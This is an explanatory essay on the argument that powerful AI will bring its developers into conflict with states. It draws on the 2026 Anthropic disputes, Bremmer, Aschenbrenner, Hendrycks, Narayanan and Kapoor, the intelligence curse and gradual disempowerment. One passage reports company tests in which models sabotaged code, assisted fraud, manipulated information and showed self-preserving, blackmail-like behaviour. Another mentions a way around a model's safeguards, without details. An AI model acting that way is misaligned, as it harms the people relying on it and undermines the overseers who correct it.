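# Why powerful AI is expected to challenge political power and set developers against the state

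## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Several writers on politics and technology expect governments to clash with the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that AI able to do most economic, military and administrative work would be a source of power on the scale of an army or a tax system. A handful of companies would hold that power first, they argue, and no government could leave it with them for long. Some add that the party in office would make little difference, because any government would face the same problem.

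The idea had circulated for years in policy magazines and forecasting essays. In 2026, two disputes between the Trump administration and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, brought it into the newspapers. In the first, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after they disagreed over the use of the company's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the second, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a new Anthropic model, Fable, after Amazon found a way around some of its safeguards.

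By then the technology was in serious use. In March, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) wrote in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, had within a few months become reliable on increasingly long tasks, and that the public could already use them. According to Adam Segal (2026), in *The AI Balance of Power* for the Council on Foreign Relations, US forces used Claude to support operations in Iran even as the Pentagon was penalising its maker.

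The claim breaks into four steps:

1. AI will confer decisive economic, military and administrative power.
2. At first, that power will sit largely with a few private developers.
3. States will not leave such power outside their control.
4. The pressure to act falls on whoever holds office, of whatever party.

Each step needs its own evidence. Whether AI confers decisive power depends on how far the technology advances. Segal reports that many leaders of the top AI companies think superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, could arrive within three to five years, while other researchers are more sceptical. Whether private firms will hold the power depends partly on money. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024, though the figures cover different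 periods and the first excludes military spending. The only evidence of what states will tolerate is how officials act when a developer refuses them something. The point about parties is the hardest to check because any one dispute happens under one administration. Testing it requires comparing successive governments or different countries.

The full conclusion needs all four steps, so it is less likely than any one of them. If a reader gives the first step an 80% chance, and each later step an 80% chance if the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, chance. It also matters which step fails. If cheap copies of the best models spread everywhere, AI may be very powerful, but governments would have to police millions of users instead of confronting a small group of companies.

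### The terms

Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, defined "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers tended to underestimate how large a change this meant, so Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. The measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

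"Transformative AI" refers to AI's effects on the world economy, state power and international security, as the Alignment Forum's entry *Transformative AI* explains. "Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) refer instead to what a system can do. Defining AI by its effects is useful in a political argument, but it also makes it easy to argue in a circle. If "transformative" already means "changes who holds power", then no evidence could count against the claim that transformative AI will confer power. The claim is informative only as a prediction that companies will build systems whose possession decides who wins wars, who dominates markets and how well a government can run a country. The comparison with past revolutions is also loose, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable"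 to the industrial revolution would consist of.

A developer is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Chip makers and owners of data centres matter too, but the argument is mainly about developers because they decide how a model behaves and who may use it.

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. The state in this sense is distinct from the government of the day. People other than officials may use force, but only as far as the state permits. A private company can therefore make missiles for the army without breaking the monopoly. It would break the monopoly if it could decide, against the will of the state, whether anyone used force.

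Weber also described how modern states formed as monarchs took the means of administration, warfare and finance from the private individuals who had owned them, until a single head controlled them all. Private ownership of an AI that could administer and fight would partly reverse that process, which is one reason his definition recurs in the debate.

Max Weber separated political officials, whom a leader can transfer or dismiss at will, from administrative officials, who carry out their superiors' orders even when they think them wrong. Presidents and their appointees leave, but the armed forces, courts, legislature and agencies remain, as do their tasks, such as defending the territory. Some writers say that the pressure on developers does not depend on which party is in power. They mean that it comes from those lasting institutions and tasks, and that each new office-holder inherits it.

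### Where the idea came from

The political scientist Ian Bremmer, who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, gave the argument its first well-known form in 2021, when it was mostly about social networks and cloud computing. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021), a summary of his *Foreign Affairs* essay "The Technopolar Moment", he argued that a few technology companies had begun to behave as sovereigns in competition with states. A "technopolar" world is one in which such companies are powers in their own right. His main example was the aftermath of the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. The companies made these decisions themselves, while Congress and the courts took no effective action.

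Bremmer wrote that governments could still exert power over technology companies if they chose to, because the companies' servers, staff and money all sit in territory that some state controls. He doubted that governments would give up power without resisting. Other scholars, including Daniel Drezner in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, rejected the idea of technopolarity altogether.

Two years later, Bremmer applied the thesis to AI with Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI developer Inflection AI. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argued in *The AI power paradox* that AI's creators are geopolitical actors "whether they admit it or not". They wrote that, outside China, a handful of firms decided what the models could do, who had access to them, and where and how anyone could use them. These firms guarded their computing power and algorithms closely, so they alone understood most of what they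 were making. Lawmakers could not keep pace; the European Union had taken a decade or more to bring in its rules for earlier digital technology. Bremmer and Suleyman accepted that the leading firms might lose their position to many smaller ones as models became cheap to copy, but they thought the AI revolution would take place outside government either way.

They expected AI to weaken Western states, and did not predict that states would seize the technology. They thought private businesses would set AI's course for at least the next few years, regardless of what policymakers in Washington or Brussels did. China was the exception, because the party-state had already absorbed its technology companies. They proposed bringing developers into the negotiations over rules, with a final veto for states, and setting up an international body that could respond to AI crises much as the Financial Stability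 Board watches over global finance.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected the state to do far more. In *The Project*, a chapter of his book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicted that the US government would be running the effort to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, and he wrote that the country would need this "regardless of the Administration". He presented this as what would happen, whether or not anyone liked it. The prediction rests on his forecast that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. Trent Kannegieter (2024), writing in *Lawfare*, thought the assumptions behind that forecast needed much more scrutiny.

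The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was a test case for these forecasts. In March 2026 Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, argued that a company building something as powerful as nuclear weapons must either accept a subordinate place or expect the United States to break it. Smith, a friend of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, sided with Thompson and called the dispute "a fundamental and inevitable conflict" between the nation-state and the corporation. John Gruber (2026) read a passage in Thompson's column as a case against rule by corporations, while the journalist Nilay Patel, whom he quotes, read it as a case for fascism.

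The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat (2026) brought the idea to a general audience in June, during the dispute over Fable, in *The battle with Anthropic is the start of a new kind of conflict*. He found it ironic that a White House that favoured free markets in AI had twice used severe regulatory measures against a leading American developer, and that the developer, which said it wanted democratic oversight, had objected each time. He also attributed part of the conflict to personal distrust between libertarians in the administration and the people who run Anthropic, whom he associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Yet he called the struggle "overdetermined" by the trajectory of the models, meaning that even with different people in the White House and at the company, too much power would be at stake for the fight to stop.

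Douthat saw two contests, one inside the United States and one between countries. In the first, officials want a meaningful veto over developers without destroying their ability to innovate, and developers want to keep control of their models and have some influence over how governments use them. He thought this could lead to nationalisation in all but name, to something close to a corporate takeover of the government, or to a partnership with companies too big for the state to let fail. In the second, he read the Fable order as a warning to the rest of the world that Washington would control the "on-off switch" of American models. He granted that this might be too alarmist, since freely available models could stay competitive and ordinary trade could continue. He added that many AI forecasters would find his sketch optimistic, because in it humans are still the ones fighting for control.

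### What counts as conflict

These writers do not all mean the same thing by "conflict", and the strength of the claim depends on which meaning they intend.

The mildest form of conflict is hard bargaining, in which a ministry and a company disagree about terms and either can walk away. Regulation goes further because a company cannot decline it, but it applies to a whole industry and sometimes has the industry's support. Bremmer and Suleyman noted that American politicians of both parties were calling for regulatory action on AI in 2023. If conflict means only bargaining and regulation, the claim is almost certainly true but hardly specific to AI, since governments also bargain with and regulate banks, airlines and drug companies.

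Coercion begins when officials use a legal power against a particular company to change what it does. The supply-chain label is a clear example, because Congress meant that power for compromised suppliers and the Pentagon used it in a dispute over contract terms. Other cases are less clear. An official may regard an export order as an ordinary security measure, while the company that receives it may regard it as a threat. In a takeover, the state gains control of the company's decisions. It can do this by taking ownership (nationalisation) or through soft nationalisation, in which the company stays formally private but contracts, licences or security rules give officials control of the important decisions. Aschenbrenner thought soft nationalisation more likely and compared it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

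A developer or its owner can also capture the government. Bremmer came to worry about this more than about open struggle. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), he wrote that some of Silicon Valley's leading figures had stopped trying to escape the American state and had begun trying to take it over, and that the danger was now a fusion of Silicon Valley and the state. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) describes technology billionaires having a similar influence over states. Capture is hard to see from outside because officials and executives would agree with one another, so there would be no lawsuits or sanctions to count.

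The strong version of the claim is that governments of any party will coerce or take over the leading developers unless the developers submit or capture the government first. Thompson, Smith and Aschenbrenner come close to this, while Douthat leaves the outcome open. Bremmer and Suleyman expected officials to fall behind, so a government that intervenes forcefully and gets its way is evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast and against theirs.

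## How could AI move power between states and firms?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that an agent is powerful if it affects others more than they affect it, a definition Reis (2025) quotes in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* when discussing the growing influence of AI companies. By this definition, a government that relies on a developer has lost little power if the developer relies on the government even more. Writers on AI describe five ways the balance of power could shift towards developers. Rivalry between states is a separate pressure that affects all five.

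### Military and cyber capability

A company that makes fighter aircraft usually has its own government as its main customer and needs that government's permission to sell abroad. AI developers build a general product for a mass market and sell some of it to the armed forces. Over the year to September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), a summary of the company's filing for its planned stock-market listing. No single customer accounted for more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Such a company can survive losing a Pentagon contract, so the Pentagon has less leverage over it as a buyer than it has over an aircraft maker.

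The use of Claude in the Iran operations is evidence that the armed forces want commercial models. It doesn't show how much the model contributed, since "support" could mean anything from summarising reports to helping choose targets.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage that superintelligence could give a state. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.) "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would defeat deterrence itself, perhaps by locating every nuclear submarine or intercepting every missile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and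 Wang think superintelligence would speed up all military research, so its owner would not need to know in advance which weapon to look for. These weapons are hypothetical, and *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States spent heavily on an impermeable missile shield during the Cold War and failed to build one.

Cyberattack is less speculative. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who doubt most forecasts of sudden change, discuss it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that automated tools have been finding software flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks. These tools ended up improving security because defenders had them too, along with better access to the systems being tested. They accept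 that language models are a real improvement at finding flaws, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic about defence because operators of critical infrastructure often can't interrupt their systems for repairs and so leave known flaws open for years. Either way, a government could come to need a developer's help to protect its country, even if it never wanted a new weapon.

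### Dependence on a supplier

When a ministry adopts a model, its staff write instructions for it, engineers connect it to databases, and security officials approve it for particular networks. A rival model may respond differently to the same instructions, so switching means repeating much of this work. The more a ministry has built around a model, the more it would lose if the supplier withdrew or refused a particular use.

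US forces kept using Claude during the dispute, which suggests that they could not replace it immediately. This is weak evidence of lasting dependence, because an army in the middle of a campaign might keep using any working tool for a few months.

Anthropic's commercial customers have clearly increased their use of its AI. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports a "net revenue retention" of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. This higher spending does not necessarily lock them in. Anthropic charges mostly by use, so customers can cut their spending quickly, and it warned investors that some large customers might do so. Anthropic also depends on its five largest customers, which provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

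Hendrycks and colleagues expect dependence on AI to become almost irreversible. Competitors who automate would outpace those who don't, people would lose the skills to take the work back, and switching the systems off would become as disruptive as switching off the power grid. Their argument is about dependence on AI in general, and a government could depend completely on AI and still have the upper hand over each developer if it could choose among several and move between them without too much expense or disruption.

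Smaller countries have fewer choices. Segal suggests that developers could cut weaker states off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare a country that relies on foreign AI to an air force that flies from another country's airfields and can lose access to them.

### What developers know before officials do

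Developers train and test a model before anyone else can use it. Segal thinks governments may therefore be unprepared for a sudden advance, or unaware of weaknesses in systems they already use.

Much of what the public knows about dangerous behaviour in AI models comes from the companies' own research. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), a news report on the prospectus, mentions controlled tests in which advanced systems sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information. Anthropic told investors that its models could show "self-preserving behaviors", including behaviour "resembling blackmail". Publishing such findings lets the public learn more of what the company knows, but the company still chooses most of the tests and decides how to describe the results.

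Developers don't know everything about their models either. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, regards AI as abnormal partly because it develops abilities its makers did not foresee. Officials also know things developers don't, such as which military systems are vulnerable and what foreign intelligence services are doing. A developer may know that its model can find a certain kind of flaw without knowing that a weapons system contains one.

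Governments can also force companies to disclose information. Anthropic published its accounts because American law requires this of companies that want to sell shares on the stock market. A legislature could require similar disclosure of test results. Outside evaluators would also help. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a sign that it will let some evaluators work inside the company. Developers have a large advantage in knowledge at present, but it depends on what the law lets them keep private.

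### Money and infrastructure

Anthropic's filing gives an unusually clear view of the finances of a company whose main business is building AI models. The figures below come from press summaries and commentary. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in such a filing, but not of the half-year figures.

| Anthropic | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2024 | $386 million | Annual accounts |
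| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts |
| Revenue, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | Half-year accounts, no audit required |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | Press report, self-reported |
| Operating loss, January to June 2026 | $693 million | Half-year accounts, no audit required |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 June 2026 | $131.7 billion | Half-year accounts, no audit required |
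| Future spending on computing | $637 billion to $800 billion | Outsiders' totals |

The half-year net loss was $80.7 billion, far larger than the operating loss. Of that, $72.4 billion was a non-cash accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026).

Such a company is still small beside a major state. At the rate of its latest quarter, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year. The US federal government collected roughly $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, nearly 80 times as much. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is much larger, but its 2024 revenue of about $350 billion, mostly from advertising, was about 7% of what the federal government collected that year.

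Comparisons between a company's market value and a country's GDP are misleading. A market value is the price investors put on all of a company's future profits, while GDP is what a country produces in one year. Market values also change quickly. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, but this drop did not mean the company had half a trillion dollars less to spend.

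Developers look much stronger if we compare only AI spending. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who thought it "plausible" that private spending on advanced AI now exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country. The researchers work for one of the companies doing the spending, and they compared a whole industry with single governments. But even if they are only roughly right, few states could build a leading model of their own without a large change in their priorities. The United States could afford to, but has so far left most of the work to companies.

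Planned spending on data centres is both a source of power and a burden. Kahawatungu, a Kenyan news site, puts the total of Anthropic's named computing contracts at about $637 billion, while Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion, both spread over many years. Paid evenly over seven years, the lower sum would come to about $91 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current annual rate of revenue. Anthropic has to keep growing to meet its plans, so a government that closed off a large part of its market could do it serious harm.

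Anthropic also rents much of this capacity from suppliers including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, some of which sell competing models. The owners of the data centres therefore have some power over Anthropic. These owners all need land, electricity and building permits, which governments control.

### The automation of AI research

If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, the company with the best system could use it to build a better one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this process an "intelligence recursion" when it is fully automated. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

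Making some research tasks 100 times faster can speed up research as a whole by far less. Suppose that AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and that the rest goes on at human speed. If the tasks follow one another, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With *s* = 100, automating half the work makes research only about twice as fast, and a tenfold speed-up requires automating about 91% of it. The remaining tasks, such as waiting for a long experiment to finish or for new chips to arrive, limit how fast research can go.

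This could widen a lead. Suppose one developer reaches the tenfold speed-up three months before its nearest rival. In those three months it makes as much progress as it would previously have made in 30 months. The rival may then speed up by the same amount and stay three months behind, but the difference in ability between their systems would be ten times what it used to be. If the automated systems also needed huge numbers of chips, a rival with fewer chips might never catch up.

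Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it was increasingly using AI to speed up its own research, and that its models' capabilities might therefore advance faster than its safety work. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that automated improvement is the core of the business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The prospectus is the company's own account of itself, and the research it describes is well short of fully automated.

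Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automation would have the effects others predict. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argued that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, where better technical design can't remove them. They also thought researchers were nowhere near achieving it, but that judgement was made in September 2025 and could soon be out of date. The argument about outside obstacles would still apply if research became much faster, at least where progress depends on customers, regulators or physical construction.

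### Rivalry between states

Governments would have reason to want powerful AI even if no developer defied them. States have no authority above them, so each relies on its own strength. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that strength to depend increasingly on the quality of a country's AI systems and the number of chips it has to run them. In the past, a country needed a large or wealthy population to produce a great deal, but AI would let it turn capital directly into labour.

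The contest is now mostly between the United States and China. Segal counts 40 notable American models in 2024, 15 Chinese and three European. A government in such a contest can't easily restrain its own developers, because anything that slows them may help its rival. Reis argues that states often have more to gain from relying on powerful companies than from constraining them. She cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who describe how the United States preferred to privatise and exploit the internet rather than regulate it with other countries. The country's near-monopoly on the flow of information gave it great surveillance power.

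The same rivalry makes governments afraid of losing control of their developers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to build a superintelligence, because they would be at the builder's mercy if it kept control of the system, and everyone would be in danger if it didn't. They might begin with spying and secretly corrupting the training, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

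If they are right, a private company could expose its country to attack. An American company might see starting fully automated research as an ordinary business decision, while the Chinese government might see it as a bid for world domination. American officials would have to deal with the consequences whether or not they had approved the decision. They would also want a say in the company's security. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to let an attacker spy on most AI companies.

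Aschenbrenner expected a state-run project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose one because satellites could easily spot it and China would regard it as a threat. They instead want governments to restrict access to chips, protect the models and deter one another.

The theory depends on whether anyone could win the race outright. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the race has no finish line and that AI develops continuously, with advances that competitors can copy. It notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If no one could win permanently, rivals would have less reason to risk a war by attacking a data centre. But Clancy and Naugle point out that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones, though an attack during a war differs from a strike to stop a rival's research.

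### The case that power comes from adoption

All of this assumes that having the best model matters a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor questioned that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but slowly. They expect AI's transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades.

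"AI as Normal Technology" separates the development of a technology from its effects. Researchers first discover a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. People learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to make full use of them. Narayanan's World Bank slides on the paper give examples of each stage. Progress can stall at any stage, and a better model speeds up only some of them. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though better technology is available and the cost of failing to modernise is enormous.

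In their account, AI produces benefits and harms when people deploy it, so power over AI lies with everyone who decides how to use it, including hospitals, banks, regulators and armies as well as developers. A company could have the best model and still be unable to make a ministry reorganise itself. Governments would also have many chances to intervene without having to control the developer.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reached a similar conclusion from the history of great powers. In his 2023 testimony to the US Senate Intelligence Committee, he distinguished a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity to spread innovations through its economy, and argued that China was much weaker in technology than its inventions suggested. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* draws on the histories of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, according to Good Authority's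 *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Ding attributed Britain's rise more to the gradual spread of machine-making across many industries than to the common explanation, its dominance of the new cotton textile industry. Similarly, the country that gains most from AI might be one with many competent engineers and ordinary businesses that use it well, even if the best models come from elsewhere. Hao Chen, in a Q&A with Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, describes China's own strategy as "diffusion-forward".

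In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed and that progress has strict speed limits. Past technologies are an uncertain guide to how fast AI would spread. Factories had to install electric motors and retrain their workers, while an AI agent arrives over the internet and might help install itself.

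New models can't settle this argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. The relevant evidence is how widely and deeply people use AI, and the figures for 2026 are mixed. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year grew more than twelvefold in a year, and they included over half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Businesses are clearly trying AI already, rather than decades from now. But $100,000 is less than many of these companies pay one engineer, so a company can spend that amount without changing much about how it works.

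The wider economy had changed little. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with Derek Thompson that American growth was average, that unemployment was below 5%, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. National averages can hide losses among particular groups, and effects may arrive later. Still, their theory predicts rapid sales with little visible effect on the economy in the early years. That pattern is much harder to reconcile with the view that AI has already made developers economically indispensable to the state.

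The objection is weaker for military and cyber power. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that an attacker can do harm without slow organisational change. A small intelligence unit could use an exceptional hacking tool within days, while an army reorganising its logistics around AI would face the same delays as any large company. If AI gives developers decisive power soon, that power will probably come from a few dangerous capabilities rather than from control of the economy.

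### Open-weight models

Even a dangerous capability gives a developer power only while others lack it. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models, including open-weight ones, are at most a few months behind the best private ones. Asia Society puts the gap between the leading American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. The two estimates measure different gaps, since not all Chinese models are open, and the size of either gap depends on the tests used.

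A short lag between private and open models weakens developers, because a government that disliked one company's terms could run an open model on its own computers and accept slightly worse performance. No supplier could then forbid a use or withdraw the model. The short lag also weakens governments, because restricting a private model would delay the spread of its capabilities by only a few months. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should spend that time strengthening their defences. To delay the spread for longer, officials would have to restrict open models too, which would mean controlling what researchers could publish.

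Whether open models keep spreading power depends partly on automated research. In the example above, a lag of three months came to represent 30 months of progress at the old speed. Companies may also stop publishing weights if the models become more valuable or more dangerous. And weights are of limited use without chips, so a small country could download the same model as a superpower but run far fewer copies. In May 2025, according to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15%.

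## What would happen to the political weight of ordinary people?

Rulers have long needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff government offices, and that need has given ordinary people some power over their rulers. If machines could do most of this work, governments and companies might no longer need most people's cooperation, regardless of which controlled the machines.

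### Why rulers have needed people

A ruler who depends on people has to worry that they will stop cooperating. Workers can strike, taxpayers can hide their income, conscripts can desert, and officials can delay an order until it no longer matters. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish this implicit influence from the explicit influence people have when they vote or choose what to buy. They think the implicit kind may matter more but is hard to notice because no one has ever seen a society without it.

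The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for money and soldiers. Governments had reason to build schools when they wanted skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they wanted a motivated mass army. The political scientist Margaret Levi added that even tax collection depends largely on voluntary compliance, since no state has the resources to force everyone to pay. Dictators also need people, at least to staff the police and the army.

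Historically, rulers who needed ordinary people were more likely to make concessions to them, but being needed has never been enough to secure rights. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved, and the Soviet Union conscripted millions of soldiers without giving them a free vote. People gain power from a ruler's dependence only if enough of them can together refuse to cooperate and survive the consequences.

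### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Its model is the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource rather than on taxes from its people's work. Drago coined the term "intelligence curse" in an earlier newsletter post, building on an essay in which Laine argued that AI able to replace workers would weaken society's incentives to care about people.

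A government that taxes wages earns more when its people become more productive, so schools, roads and reliable courts partly pay for themselves. An oil state, by contrast, can sell its oil whether or not most of its people can read. If AI did most of the work in an economy, the government's revenue would come from the companies that built and used it, and educating people would no longer raise tax revenue. Companies would likewise have little reason to train and pay human staff. As wages disappeared, so would the businesses that sell to ordinary people, leaving governments and companies to trade land, energy, computing power and whatever else they wanted from one another.

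Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached a similar share, they argue, the curse would be taking hold. The United States is nowhere near this, because even Anthropic's total revenue is small compared with the federal government's.

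The comparison with oil is inexact because most oil states own their oil, whereas private developers would be the first to collect the income from AI. A government that relied on taxing developers would depend on them as it now depends on workers, and they would gain some of the bargaining power that workers had lost. The government could end this dependence by taking control of the income, but it would then be much closer to a real rentier state.

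Drago and Laine accept that incentives alone don't determine what happens, because cultures and institutions change slowly. But they think incentives do determine the outcome in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies became rigidly hierarchical, while industrial states came to need educated workers and fairly free scientists and entrepreneurs.

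### What oil wealth did to democracy

Political scientists have studied the "resource curse" in hundreds of papers and still disagree about it. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. This is mainly evidence that oil helps existing dictatorships survive, and much weaker evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships.

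In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed even the narrower finding. Earlier studies mostly compared different countries over fairly short periods. Saudi Arabia has more oil and less democracy than Denmark, but the two also differ in their history, religion and neighbours, any of which might explain the gap. Haber and Menaldo collected data for 1800 to 2006 and compared each country with its own past. Their models gave each country its own constant, called a fixed effect, to account for anything about the country that does not change. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic, or fail to become more so, as its oil income rises. They found no systematic tendency for this to happen.

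Cause and effect may also run the other way. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?*, a 2010 post by New York University's Development Research Institute, describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and poor institutions make countries dependent on resources. A civil war drives out factories and investors but leaves the oil in the ground, so oil makes up a larger share of the remaining economy.

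In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross argued that Haber and Menaldo, who had studied two centuries of data, missed a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the profits themselves. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data, they found that oil hindered democracy after that change. If they are right, the danger comes less from a country having a valuable resource than from its government receiving the income directly. By analogy, citizens would have more to fear from a government that owned its country's AI than from one that taxed several competing developers.

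Researchers also disagree about how oil would cause harm, as Ross's 2018 review acknowledges. Drago and Laine rely mostly on one mechanism, the ruler's independence from taxpayers. Oil money might instead keep dictators in power by paying for larger police forces or for subsidies that keep the public content.

Governments with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from their resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were poor autocracies in 1970. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of rulers like Oman's to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would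 last once a government had AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

They also cite research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracy beforehand, most famously Norway, avoided the harm. This evidence suggests that people in existing dictatorships have more to fear from the intelligence curse than people in the United States or western Europe. But every oil state in these studies still needed human soldiers, police and officials, so the studies can't show what a government would do if it needed hardly anyone.

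### Gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine describe powerful people who stop investing in everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if no one wanted that to happen. Companies and ministries would replace staff because AI was cheaper, faster or easier to control, and those that held back would fall behind competitors. Eventually, the politicians and executives who made these decisions might lose control as well.

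The argument starts with the economy. American workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%, so most production is done by people and for people. If wages fell towards zero and the government did not replace the lost income, people would have less money to spend and therefore less influence over what companies made.

A similar process could happen in government. Ministers might first ask an AI to draft laws, then to advise on which laws to pass, and eventually to explain what the existing law was. Officials would need more AI to check the results. Elections would continue, but the winners would decide less. Rivalry with other countries would make it risky to move slowly.

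Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people live well but no longer steer events, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they cannot secure food, land or basic freedom. They think a society could pass from the first to the second because its systems affect each other. For example, companies that profited from automation could spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and so block laws that would protect workers.

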